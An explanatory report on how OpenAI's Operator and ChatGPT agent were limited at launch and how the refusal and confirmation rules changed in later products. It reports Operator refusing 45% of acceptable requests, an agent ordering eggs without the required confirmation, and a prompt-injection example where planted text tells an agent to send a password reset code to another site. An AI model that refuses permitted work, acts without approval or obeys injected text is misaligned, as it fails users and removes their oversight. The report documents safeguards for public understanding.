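# The launch limits on OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent, and which were later relaxed

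## The agents, their launch limits and what counts as relaxing one

Operator and ChatGPT agent were AI agents made by OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. An AI agent carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. A user could ask either one to order groceries or book a campsite, and it would open a web browser, find the right website and work through the pages. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 and merged it into ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It has since withdrawn both in favour of newer parts of ChatGPT.

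OpenAI put four limits on the agents at launch. Under *proactive refusal*, the agent declined lawful tasks that OpenAI judged too risky for it, such as bank transfers. Under *confirmation*, the agent paused to ask for the user's approval just before a consequential action, meaning one that changes something in the world and may be hard to undo, like placing an order or sending an email. In *takeover mode*, the user controlled the agent's browser, usually to enter a password or card number, and the agent took no screenshots while they did. *Watch mode* paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email, whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

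OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the product, ties the proactive refusals to "this early stage". Most of the later changes came when one product replaced another, so tracing a limit requires knowing which product replaced which.

### How the agents work

Operator's software took a screenshot of a browser running on a remote computer and sent it, along with the user's request, to a model called the Computer-Using Agent. The model chose an action, such as clicking on a certain spot or typing a word, and the software carried it out and took a new screenshot. This repeated until the task was complete or the agent needed the user. The agent could therefore use websites without a custom connection to each one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025).

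The software that moves the mouse handles a click on "next page" and a click on "place order" in the same way, so safety depends on recognising what a click will do. Operator relied largely on the model itself to do this.

OpenAI used supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples, to teach the model to read a screen and click the right button. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for what works, to teach it to reason, correct its errors and cope with surprises. The model still misread some text. In one test, OpenAI asked Operator to find a particular Ebola genome in a public archive and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never reported the letters correctly. It had similar trouble with access keys and Bitcoin addresses, because it almost always read them off the screen instead of copying and pasting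 them.

ChatGPT agent kept the visual browser and added a text-only browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors, which are links to apps such as Gmail. It could look up a calendar through a connector, then switch to the visual browser for a site that only works with a mouse. Both products have since ended, but *Using your computer and browser*, OpenAI's documentation for its newer tools, still describes ChatGPT as using the same basic method of reading the screen, clicking and typing.

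### The products in order

| Date | Product | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI released it as a research preview for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro |
| May 2025 | Operator | OpenAI moved it from a model based on GPT-4o to one based on o3, a newer reasoning model |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI launched it for Pro, Plus and Team plans; Enterprise and Edu plans followed on 8 August |
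| Some weeks after 17 July 2025 | Operator | Its separate website closed |
| October 2025 | Atlas | OpenAI released this web browser, in which the agent could act inside the user's own browser |
| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | OpenAI introduced it for long, multi-step tasks, with a remote "cloud browser"; the same day it announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August |
| Summer 2026, exact date unclear | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI withdrew it in favour of ChatGPT Work |
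| 25 August 2026 | Cloud browser | OpenAI extended it to some websites that need a sign-in |
| 29 September 2026 | Dots | OpenAI introduced these always-on personal agents, which keep working between conversations |
| 13 November 2026 | ChatGPT Wallet | OpenAI gave dots a way to pay without seeing the card number |
| 2 December 2026 | Dots and Wallet | OpenAI extended both to the cheaper Plus plan, with Wallet still limited to the US |

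OpenAI's launch posts give most of the 2025 dates. By the time it published *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI was describing Operator's model as an "o3‑powered CUA" (Computer-Using Agent). OpenAI promised in that post to keep Operator's site open for "a few more weeks", and its *ChatGPT agent* release notes also gave the closure as "coming weeks" away, without naming a day.

For 2026, the strongest evidence is OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, where every entry is dated. OpenAI's help pages have only stamps such as "last month", and the company edits them in place. The *ChatGPT agent* help page, for example, opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available, which directs readers to ChatGPT Work, but older text below it still lists the plans on which agent mode is "currently available". The Wallet date comes from OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of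 its release notes, and the December expansion from *OpenAI Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects software announcements.

The end date of ChatGPT agent is the hardest to establish. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI still listed agent mode among the functions that an optional security setting would switch off. Some time later, it began to disappear from users' menus. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, Bradleycooper asked whether OpenAI had removed it without notice. The first official-sounding reply described the disappearance as a fault under investigation and suggested typing "@agent" as a workaround, but others soon found that this didn't work either. Other posts in the thread complain that ChatGPT Work could not yet handle logins. Work appeared on 9 July and gained sign-in on 25 August, so those complaints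 probably date from between the two, and the old agent had gone by then, at least for these users.

The newer products also differ in where the agent works. OpenAI advertised in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* that ChatGPT in Atlas helped "in the window right where you are". The cloud browser runs on a separate computer with its own cookies and does not use the accounts already signed in on the user's device. A dot also has its own cloud computer, and it may be working when its user does not have ChatGPT open.

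### The policy behind the limits

OpenAI explained its reasoning in the Operator system card. It separated *tasks*, the goals a user brings, from *actions*, the steps an agent could take to reach them. It ranked both by how severe the harm to the user or others could be and how easily someone could reverse it.

OpenAI gives the example of buying a pair of shoes, which involves searching online, going to the retailer's checkout page and completing the purchase. A poor search does no damage, but buying the wrong pair is inconvenient and frustrating, so the policy calls for a safeguard at the moment of purchase. The agent also needs approval to send an email or delete a calendar event. OpenAI judged the risk of buying or selling stocks too significant and barred the agent from doing so at all, presumably because the losses could be larger and harder to recover than with shoes.

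OpenAI ran the model with no safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday requests and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The reminder is hard to rank by reversibility, because correcting the date takes seconds but only helps if somebody notices the error before the dose is due.

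OpenAI also sorted the risks by whether they came from a harmful user request, a harmful mistake by the model or a hostile website. Operator refused harmful requests, such as an order for a regulated chemical, under OpenAI's general usage policies. Proactive refusals instead cover lawful requests that OpenAI does not yet trust the agent to handle. The system card classes proactive refusals, confirmations and watch mode as protections against the model's own mistakes.

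Hostile websites create a risk of *prompt injection*, which is text planted in a web page, email or file to make the agent follow a stranger's instructions. This can do real damage because the agent can act on those instructions. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* compares it to phishing, with the agent as the target instead of a person. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent with access to the user's calendar and email is looking for a restaurant for a group dinner. It comes across a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another website.

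The limits against mistakes also help against attacks, and OpenAI called them "speed bumps for potential attackers". An agent tricked into drafting an email must still ask before sending it, and a user who is watching may notice that something is wrong. Loosening a confirmation requirement because users find it tedious therefore removes an obstacle for attackers too.

To measure how well the agent observed its limits, OpenAI mostly used *recall*. Of all the cases where the agent should have refused or asked, recall is the share in which it did:

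recall = cases where it refused or asked as it should ÷ all cases where it should have

OpenAI reported an average recall of 92% for Operator's confirmations. An agent has that recall if it asks for confirmation on 92 of the 100 occasions when it should. Recall doesn't measure unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%, even though it would annoy its user. A later model can therefore ask far less often than Operator did without losing recall, provided it only drops questions that the policy never required.

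### Rules, training, enforcement and settings

An agent's behaviour can change without a change in OpenAI's rules. The *written rule* is what OpenAI publishes, for instance that the agent asks before completing a purchase. The *trained behaviour* is what the model does when a purchase comes up. At Operator's launch, OpenAI wrote that the agent "should ask for approval" before any significant action, wording that allowed for a difference between the two.

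That gap can widen without a change to the rule, most obviously when OpenAI swaps in a new model that asks the user less often. It can also depend on who is giving the instructions. In March 2025 OpenAI opened Operator's model to outside developers, who could edit its system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. OpenAI warned that this made it easier to get the model to take actions that its policy disallowed. More recently, in the announcement of 2 December 2026 that Releasebot reproduces, OpenAI wrote that dots had become "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", while still checking before important actions. The company presented this as better judgement, and it may well be, but it also changes how often the agent asks under a rule whose wording is much the same as before.

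*Product enforcement* works outside the agent's model. In watch mode, for example, the product paused the agent automatically when the user went away. A list of blocked websites is another example. Planted text might cause a model to skip a question, but the automatic pause does not depend on the model to stop. Operator also had a monitor that paused the task when it detected a suspected prompt injection on the screen, but this enforcement was less firm because the monitor was itself a trained model and could miss injections.

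A *user setting* lets the user choose how strict a limit is. In the cloud browser, for example, ChatGPT asks by default before it opens a new website. The user can instead have it ask only about addresses that seem unsafe, or let it open every site without asking, which OpenAI advises against. Anyone who never opens the settings page gets the default, so changing the default can matter more than adding an option.

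Users cannot always tell which of these has stopped an agent. One person in the forum thread wanted ChatGPT Work to check a test website, as the old agent had done, and logged in by hand, but Work still would not continue. When the user asked why, the reply cited its "browser-control environment". A model's account of its own restrictions is weak evidence, but this one fits what OpenAI had published about the cloud browser at the time.

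### Kept, softened, dropped and tightened

A limit is *kept* if the later product applies it to the same sort of case as at launch. Operator was supposed to ask before submitting an order, and the current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the agent still asks the user before making a payment or confirming a booking. Risk can change even when a limit is kept. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it reported that it had strengthened Operator's controls but that the overall risk was higher because the new agent had more tools and more users.

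A limit is *softened* if it still applies but covers fewer cases, or if users can now loosen it. Confirmation is softened in dots because users can define in advance what a dot may do on its own, whereas Operator was meant to ask each time, just before the action. The same limit can be kept in one product and softened in another, so any verdict has to be about a specific product.

*Dropped* means that the limit is gone. OpenAI might remove it from an existing product, or leave it out of the replacement, in which case there may be no announcement. OpenAI left watch mode, which required users to supervise ChatGPT agent on certain sites, out of the cloud browser. A cloud browser task continues after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and it pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

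A limit is *tightened* if the later product allows less than the agents did at launch. This happened with logins in July 2026. Operator and ChatGPT agent had handed the browser to the user when a site required a password. The first version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* ruled out signing in and paying, and the task stopped if a site required either. The login rule was still stricter than Operator's in early August. Later that month, less than seven weeks after ChatGPT Work appeared, OpenAI opened the cloud browser to some signed-in sites for Plus and Pro subscribers, so the rule was no longer stricter.

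## Tasks the agents refused

Operator and ChatGPT agent refused harmful requests, such as buying illegal drugs, and also some lawful ones, such as making a bank transfer. Greater reliability could make the bank transfer acceptable but not the drug purchase, so OpenAI would be more likely to relax the limits on lawful tasks.

OpenAI put regulated goods, and later gambling, under the same heading as plainly harmful tasks, even though adults in many places can legally buy wine or place a bet.

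### What each launch ruled out

OpenAI said Operator would refuse some lawful tasks, naming banking transactions, buying or selling stocks, and "high-stakes decisions". It also told users not to use Operator for fraud, spam, impersonation without consent or invasions of privacy, or to automate certain decisions, such as stock trades.

Operator's system prompt contained more detailed rules. The security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted a copy within three days of the launch, and Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quoted the passage on allowed tasks. It required Operator to refuse anything that could cause or facilitate harm, including theft, malware and invasion of privacy, as well as tasks "related to lyrics, alcohol, cigarettes, controlled substances, weapons, or gambling". Willison guessed that OpenAI included lyrics to avoid a fight with the music industry, which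 often sues.

That passage has nothing about banks or stocks, because OpenAI relied on training for those refusals. OpenAI kept the refusals when it moved Operator to a model based on o3 in May 2025. In an addendum to its o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it trained the new model to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions.

Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) stated that the combined agent should not buy or sell regulated goods, gamble, or make transfers between financial accounts. It also should not go online to find or infer personal data that people strongly expect to stay private. OpenAI described these policies as new or refined, but at least the gambling rule was already in Operator's prompt, and OpenAI was now making it public.

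The July card also put bank transfers in a different category. In January and May, OpenAI had listed refusing banking tasks as a protection against the model's own mistakes, but in July it listed refusing account transfers under harmful or disallowed requests from users. The technology site VentureBeat also grouped financial transfers with privacy violations as examples of high-risk tasks that the agent refused. OpenAI did not explain the change, which may only have been a tidier way to organise the card. But it could affect how long the refusal lasts, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has less need for protections against them, while a ban on a type of request can remain however much the model improves.

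OpenAI may also have had a legal reason for the ban. Rutledge, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, posted what appears to be ChatGPT agent's full system prompt. The copy is unofficial, though it matches the system card on the points above. It instructs the agent to decline bank transfers, bank account management and trades in financial instruments "for legal reasons". If the obstacle was legal, better accuracy alone would not remove it. But the phrase could just be a convenient explanation for the model to give users.

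Operator's prompt required it to refuse any task "related to" alcohol, which, read literally, includes looking up a restaurant's wine list. ChatGPT agent's prompt required it to refuse only purchases of alcohol, tobacco, controlled substances or weapons, and allowed it to buy prescription medication. Its list of refusals also no longer included lyrics. The later rules are softer as written because they cover fewer requests. OpenAI did not announce the change.

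OpenAI also appears to have narrowed the rule on high-stakes decisions. In January it said only that Operator refused to make them. By July the system card's test covered decisions about matters such as housing, employment or credit that used highly sensitive personal data. Under the prompt that Rutledge posted, the agent must decline a high-impact decision only if it both affects someone other than the user and relies on listed sensitive information. The January policy may have contained the same conditions even though OpenAI didn't publish them, so this change is less certain than the one for alcohol.

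### Bills, job applications and other hard cases

ChatGPT agent may pay a user's phone bill by card on the phone company's website once the user has confirmed, because this looks like what the prompt calls an everyday purchase. It should refuse to pay the same amount to the same company through the user's bank's website, because that is a bank transfer.

One reason for the distinction may be that a cardholder can often dispute a mistaken charge, while money sent by bank transfer may be hard to get back. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) later promised that purchases by agents keep the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Recoverability does not explain everything, though, because the agent should also refuse to move $500 from a user's current account to their own savings account, which is easy to reverse. The prompt allows the agent to provide information, so it can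 compare savings rates, but it cannot open a savings account.

The prompt leaves unclear whether some payments count as purchases or banking transactions. For example, if a phone company asks for a bank account number to set up a direct debit, the user is buying an everyday service on an ordinary company's website, but the money will leave the bank account without a card. The model has to decide which it is, and two models could reasonably decide differently.

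The rule on high-impact decisions makes a similar distinction in employment. It does not apply to users who want help applying for a job, because they are asking about their own affairs. When an employer asks the agent to choose among applicants, the request affects other people, and whether the agent may help depends on the information it uses. It may help rank candidates by years of experience, but not by race, health, political affiliation or reports on their performance in earlier jobs.

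The inclusion of performance reports is surprising, because many employers would consider them the fairest basis for a choice. The list also includes financial information, so a landlord cannot have the agent choose a tenant by income, although landlords normally check it. The same rule excludes nearly every decision to approve or reject a borrower, because lenders almost always need applicants' financial information. Borrowers may also be unable to have the agent apply for a credit card, since that may count as opening an account.

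OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, updated on the day ChatGPT agent launched, set a separate rule for users. It told them not to automate decisions "without human involvement" in sensitive areas, including employment, housing, credit, education, insurance and migration. An employer could follow the agent's rules by having it rank candidates on experience, without any sensitive information, and still break the rule for users by sending rejections that no person had looked at.

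### How often the agents refused

OpenAI tested whether the models followed these rules by giving them requests they should refuse. The table shows the share they refused, with a dash where OpenAI gave no figure.

| Type of request | First Operator, January 2025 | o3 Operator, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit activities | 97% | 100% | – |
| Prohibited purchases, such as regulated goods, or gambling | 97% | 100% | 97% |
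| Finding private or sensitive personal data | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Lawful high-risk tasks, such as banking and high-stakes decisions | 94% | – | – |
| High-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| High-stakes decisions based on sensitive personal data | – | – | 10 out of 10 |

Only the row on high-stakes financial tasks has figures for all three models from a single document. OpenAI described ChatGPT agent's tests on purchases and personal data differently from Operator's, so the small drops from 100% in those rows may reflect harder questions. The first Operator's 94% is its recall on artificially generated examples of all the proactive refusals, while its 92% comes from a separate test of financial tasks alone.

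The ten tests of decisions based on personal data are too few to show much. An agent that failed one in five such requests would still pass all ten about 11% of the time.

Operator achieved its results partly by refusing many requests it should have accepted. In OpenAI's test of over-refusal on a standard set of ChatGPT prompts, Operator refused 45% of acceptable requests, while GPT-4o, the model it was built on, refused 10%. OpenAI acknowledged the gap and wrote that it had tuned the refusals "to be especially cautious" for the initial release.

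Operator's greater readiness to refuse brought some benefit. Operator and GPT-4o both gave safe responses to all the clearly harmful prompts in the standard set. On a harder set, 92% of Operator's responses were safe, compared with 80% of GPT-4o's. Operator's lead was widest on requests for help with violent crime, but it did slightly worse than GPT-4o on sexual exploitation, at 70% to 77%.

The 45% figure comes from prompts that OpenAI had written to test a chatbot. They were probably much closer to forbidden subjects than a typical shopping list is, so the figure does not show what share of errands Operator refused. Someone ordering groceries may never have met a refusal unless they added wine.

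OpenAI reported in its May addendum that the o3 version of Operator refused 13% of acceptable requests, down from 30% for the first version, and 100% of requests for illicit activities, up from 97%. In January, the over-refusal rate for the first version was 45%, so OpenAI must have measured it differently in May. The 13% can therefore be compared only with the 30%.

OpenAI did not say what caused the fall, but it said it had given the new model extra safety training, including examples meant to teach "our decision boundaries on confirmations and refusals". That would help a model tell a risky request from one that only resembles it, and o3 was already better at reasoning. Outside developers did not benefit, because OpenAI kept their version on the older GPT-4o-based model.

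OpenAI's safety tests for ChatGPT agent did not include a comparable over-refusal rate, but one result suggests that the problem persisted. On multiple-choice questions designed to detect social bias, the agent did worse than o3 when the text contained enough information to answer, and most of its errors were mistaken refusals. However, these were reading questions, so they are weak evidence of how often the agent refused to carry out tasks.

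### The fall from 98% to 89%

High-stakes financial tasks are the clearest case of refusals weakening while the rule behind them stayed in place. The first Operator failed to refuse 8 in 100 such requests. The o3 version failed to refuse 2, and ChatGPT agent, which replaced it, failed to refuse 11. In the system card that lists these scores side by side, OpenAI wrote that the agent should not make account transfers, but did not comment on the drop in refusals.

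OpenAI did not report how many requests it used, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is luck. If it gave each model 100 requests, the o3 version failed on 2 and ChatGPT agent on 11. Two equally reliable models would produce a gap at least that wide about 2% of the time. With 50 requests each, the o3 version would have failed on 1 and ChatGPT agent on 5 or 6, and luck would produce a gap at least that wide 10% to 20% of the time. With several hundred requests, luck would very rarely produce such a difference. OpenAI's other tests are not a reliable guide to the number, since it used 607 tasks to test Operator's confirmations but only ten to test some of ChatGPT agent's refusals.

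Even a large test would not reveal the cause. ChatGPT agent was a different model with a terminal, a text browser and connections to other apps, and any of these might have affected its behaviour, as might its training or instructions. The prompt that Rutledge posted permits everyday purchases and prohibits bank transfers, so the agent had to distinguish between fairly similar transactions, and some failures may have been borderline payments that it mistook for purchases. OpenAI gave no examples that would show whether this happened.

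Without an over-refusal rate for ChatGPT agent, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its lower refusal score came with fewer needless refusals. That trade-off is common, because a model that refuses less often overall will usually also let more bad requests through. It is not inevitable, however, since the o3 version of Operator had fewer missed refusals and fewer needless ones than the first version.

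Even when the agent failed to refuse a transfer, it still needed the user to log in to the bank, and it was supposed to ask before moving any money. In OpenAI's tests, it asked before every financial transaction. The lower score mostly means that the agent would have asked more users to confirm a transfer instead of refusing it. This matters more for a user who has mistyped an amount and is about to approve it than for one who knows exactly what they want.

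### Blocked websites

OpenAI also blocked both agents from opening some websites. It described them as associated with the harmful or illicit activities that its usage policies prohibit, but did not name them in either system card. The block did not rely on the model to recognise a bad request, so it could stop a purchase of illegal drugs that the model had failed to refuse.

A block of this kind is too broad for most of the lawful tasks on the list. A supermarket's website sells bread as well as wine, and a bank's website shows balances as well as making transfers. OpenAI evidently let ChatGPT agent use banks' websites, because it gave a logged-in bank account as an example of where the user would have to supervise the agent. Once the agent was on a bank's website, the model itself had to refuse to make a transfer.

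When the cloud browser appeared in July 2026, OpenAI warned that some websites might be unavailable "for safety, security, or compliance reasons", which was broader than its earlier wording about illicit activities. By late November, OpenAI had replaced this warning on the help page with an explanation that some websites restrict automated visitors themselves, and it pointed website operators to instructions for letting ChatGPT in. Users could also block individual sites in their settings. These changes don't establish that OpenAI lifted its own blocks, but users now have less information about whether OpenAI or the website is blocking access.

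### What the newer products refuse

OpenAI has been most explicit about its limits on handling money in Finances, a ChatGPT feature that lets people in the United States ask questions about bank accounts they connect through Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to other apps. Quartz (2026) reported that ChatGPT had read-only access when Finances launched in May 2026. It could analyse balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it could not move money or see full account numbers.

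According to its release notes, OpenAI added credit scores to Finances on 21 September and began extending the product to users of the free and cheapest plans on 2 October. According to the November version of the product's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT still cannot move money, pay bills, make trades, open or close accounts, change retirement contributions, file taxes or freeze the user's credit. OpenAI presents these restrictions as a way of keeping accounts under the user's control.

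ChatGPT agent was supposed to refuse much of what is on this list, but Finances has stronger protection against bank transfers and trades. ChatGPT agent could reach a bank's transfer page and had to decline to use it, which it failed to do in 11% of tests. The connection in Finances is read-only, so neither a persuasive user nor a prompt injection can use it to make a transfer or trade.

That protection applies only to the connection through Finances. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work is another possible route to a bank account, and it is less clear whether the same protection applies there. The browser could not reach online banking before August 2026, when OpenAI first let it sign in to some websites. OpenAI's examples are comparing plans in a utility account, and reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software. The accounting example lets the agent change financial records,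 but not move the money they describe.

The cloud browser's help page has no list of refused tasks and no mention of bank transfers, trades, alcohol or gambling. OpenAI says there only that "ChatGPT may restrict an action" and that support varies by website. For payments in general, it promises a confirmation. OpenAI had told Operator's users plainly that the agent would decline banking transactions, but it makes no such statement on this page for the users of its successor, and does not explain the omission there. It may well have trained the current models to refuse a bank transfer in the cloud browser, as it trained the earlier ones, so the page does not show whether the behaviour has changed.

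OpenAI introduced dots in similar terms. In its release note of 29 September, it leaves the limits to the user and lists no forbidden tasks. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions. Approval is a weaker protection than refusal, because the task goes ahead if the user says yes. Dots can also make card purchases with Wallet, so the newer products extend the kind of payment that ChatGPT agent was already allowed to make.

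The rule on high-stakes decisions did not depend on ChatGPT agent continuing to exist, because OpenAI moved it into the policies that cover all its products. The 29 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibits the automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review". These areas still include employment, housing and credit, along with medical, legal and national security matters, which the guidelines for ChatGPT agent had not named. OpenAI said the update was meant to create one set of policies across its products and services.

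The October 2025 policy still sets a rule for the user, however, and it allows an agent to do most of the work. An employer could have an agent sort job applications and produce a shortlist overnight. A person would have to review the result before anyone was turned down, but the policy does not say how carefully.

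## Confirmation before consequential actions

For the tasks that OpenAI allowed, the main safeguard against a serious mistake was that the agent asked the user to confirm just before the final step. OpenAI has kept this default for payments and bookings, but its current wording is narrower than it was for Operator and may let the agent send a routine email or move a file without asking.

### When the agent had to ask

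The system prompt that Willison reproduced instructed Operator to ask for confirmation "before the final step of any task with external side effects". Its examples were purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account management and moving files. Operator was not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a cart. It should therefore ask someone buying six groceries only once, at checkout, when they can review the whole order.

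OpenAI illustrated the rule with two tasks in Gmail. In the first, the user tells Operator to send an email requesting a password reset. Operator drafts the email, then prompts the user to confirm before sending it. In the second, the user wants to delete every email under the GitHub notifications label. Operator selects the emails, then prompts the user to confirm before deleting them.

Both users had already asked for what Operator was about to do, but the question still lets them check how Operator understood the request. The draft could have the wrong address, or Operator could have selected emails the user wanted to keep.

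A confirmation differs from a clarifying question, which the agent asks because it lacks information. If a user wants a restaurant table for Friday evening but gives no time, the agent may ask for the time or guess it. OpenAI's developer guide for GPT-6 Astra, the model that runs dots, says the model is more likely to ask such questions and may stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption. An agent should never guess the answer to a confirmation. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, says OpenAI's ChatGPT agent could sometimes continue without user feedback but needed the user's input for certain steps, such as checking out a cart.

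In the cloud browser, OpenAI separates permission to open a website from approval for consequential actions. Even if a user has permanently allowed a restaurant's website, the agent should still ask before making each booking there.

In a takeover, the user carries out the step themselves. Operator's prompt required this for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. OpenAI has not always used "takeover" and "confirmation" consistently. In its research post on the Computer-Using Agent, OpenAI wrote that the model "seeks user confirmation" for entering login details and responding to CAPTCHAs, although the user's approval alone would not have got Operator past either one.

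Operator's prompt also required the agent to get confirmation before following any instructions it found in an email or on a website, even if they looked harmless. This was a defence against prompt injection.

### What confirmations were supposed to catch

When OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 everyday prompts, five of its 13 errors were hard to reverse or possibly severe. These were the email to the wrong person, the medication reminder with the wrong date, two cases of removing labels from many emails, and a food delivery order for the wrong item.

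OpenAI reported that confirmations reduced the risk by "approximately 90%", but did not explain how it arrived at the figure. The simplest reading is that confirmations eliminate nine in ten errors of every kind, which would leave 1.3 errors per 100 tasks, including 0.5 serious ones. Someone who gave the agent ten tasks a week would see about seven errors a year, two or three of them serious.

This calculation assumes that the user's tasks resemble OpenAI's prompts and that confirmations prevent minor and serious errors equally well. The sample is also small. Five serious errors in 100 tasks are compatible with a true rate of about 1.6% to 11%, so a 90% cut could leave about 0.2 to 1.1 serious errors per 100 tasks.

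The 90% figure also depends on the user. A confirmation prevents an error only if the agent asks and the user then notices that something is wrong:

errors remaining = errors without safeguards × (1 − share of occasions when the agent asks × share of errors the user notices)

Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. If that rate also held when it had made an error, users would have to notice about 98% of the errors shown to them to cut errors by 90%. If they noticed only 70%, errors would fall by 64%, leaving between four and five per 100 tasks, nearly two of them serious. OpenAI did not report how often users noticed errors, and people who approve many requests may stop reading them closely.

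Some errors are also easier to notice. In OpenAI's first Gmail example, Operator's question includes the recipient's address, so the user has a good chance of spotting a wrong one. If the agent asks only whether to save a medication reminder, the user has to look at the screen to notice a wrong date. To check a bulk change to email labels, they may have to scroll through hundreds of messages.

### How often the agents asked in OpenAI's tests

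OpenAI measured Operator's 92% recall on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. If each task called for one confirmation, Operator failed to ask for it in about 49 tasks. When OpenAI reran the test on the o3 version in May 2025, recall rose to 94%, and the new model asked before every financial transaction in the set.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported an overall recall of 91.0%. For three kinds of critical action, the agent asked for confirmation 100.0% of the time before completing financial transactions, 100.0% before changing permissions (on a shared document, for example) and 99.9% before sending high-stakes communications.

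The three overall figures, 92%, 94% and 91%, seem to show an improvement followed by a decline. But in the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also gave new, lower figures for the two versions of Operator:

| Model | Recall as first published | Recall in the July 2025 system card |
|---|---|---|
| First Operator | 92% | 90.8% |
| o3 Operator | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

OpenAI did not explain the revisions. It may have changed the tasks or how it scored them, or the models may have done a little worse when it reran the test. Figures from different system cards therefore do not form a trend. The July column gives a fairer comparison. In it, ChatGPT agent is slightly better than the first Operator and 1.1 points worse than the o3 version. If the test still had 607 tasks, two equally reliable models would differ by at least 1.1 points about half the time by chance.

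OpenAI said 91.0% was an underestimate because a large fraction of the recorded failures were "false negatives", presumably cases where the agent had asked for confirmation but the test marked it wrong. OpenAI gave no corrected figure and did not say whether the same problem had lowered Operator's scores.

The results for critical actions are more reassuring, since failing to ask for confirmation could do the most harm there. The 99.9% score also indicates a fairly large test, because a single failure in fewer than 667 attempts would have lowered it to 99.8% or less. OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts for any of the three categories. It separately checked eight tasks by hand where the agent might have shared sensitive data by mistake. The agent passed all eight, but so few tests could easily miss an occasional failure.

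If the agent almost always asked before critical actions, most of its real failures must have involved less serious actions. OpenAI did not list these failures, so it is unclear whether they were trivial edits or actions a user would have wanted to stop.

### The eggs that Operator bought without asking

In the best-documented failure outside OpenAI's tests, Operator made a purchase without asking the user first. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to search. It then ordered a dozen eggs, which arrived at his door. The total was $31.43, according to *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI.

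Operator treated a request to compare prices as a request to buy, and it skipped the confirmation that would have let Fowler correct the misunderstanding. This kind of case is difficult for a confirmation rule that depends on the model's judgement, because a model that has misread the request may also misjudge whether it needs to ask.

OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It had begun introducing stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations where the model should ask by default.

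The o3 version's perfect score on financial transactions in May 2025 fits with that promise, but OpenAI had not published a separate transaction score for the first Operator, so it is impossible to tell how much Operator had improved. The test may also have included few cases like Fowler's, where the user never asked for a purchase.

Other early users mostly noticed how often Operator asked for confirmation. On launch day, Willison wrote that the demonstration version "frequently asked users for confirmation to continue", which he considered understandable caution. Futurism argued that the need for approval undermined the idea of an agent acting on the user's behalf. The same article quoted a Reddit user with the opposite complaint, that Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". In AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, a reviewer who used Operator to shop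 for a laptop, flights and groceries found it ready to spend money with the reviewer's approval.

These reviews show that Operator could ask for confirmation too often for some people's taste and still fail to ask before a purchase. They cannot confirm or refute OpenAI's 92% figure, because none of the reviewers counted how often Operator asked or how often it should have.

### From "any significant action" to "hard to reverse"

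OpenAI has described the default rule differently for each product:

| Product | When OpenAI said the agent would ask |
|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Before "any significant action", such as submitting an order or sending an email |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Before "actions of consequence" |
| Atlas, October 2025 | Before "many important actions" |
| Cloud browser, November 2026 | Before actions that could be "hard to reverse" or that commit the user to something, for instance financially or legally |

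OpenAI probably changed only the wording of the rule between Operator and ChatGPT agent. Its launch post for ChatGPT agent used the phrase "actions of consequence", but the system card published the same day described the rule much as OpenAI had in January. The agent should ask before finalising actions that "affect the state of the world", and the examples were still completing a purchase and sending an email.

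The Atlas wording, which Willison quoted from OpenAI's help page, was a weaker promise, because an agent that asks before *many* important actions takes some without asking. OpenAI may have been admitting that training is imperfect, which was equally true of Operator.

In the cloud browser, OpenAI has kept the default rule for bookings and payments. It gives them as examples of actions before which ChatGPT "will ask you for confirmation in chat". In one of OpenAI's suggested tasks, ChatGPT finds an appointment at a US motor vehicle office and prepares the booking for the user to approve.

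The rules are less clear for routine emails, such as one telling a friend that the user will be ten minutes late. Operator had to ask before sending it, because its prompt and OpenAI's public description both included messages. The cloud browser's rule could be read either way, because sending an email is hard to reverse, but this one creates no commitment and very little depends on it.

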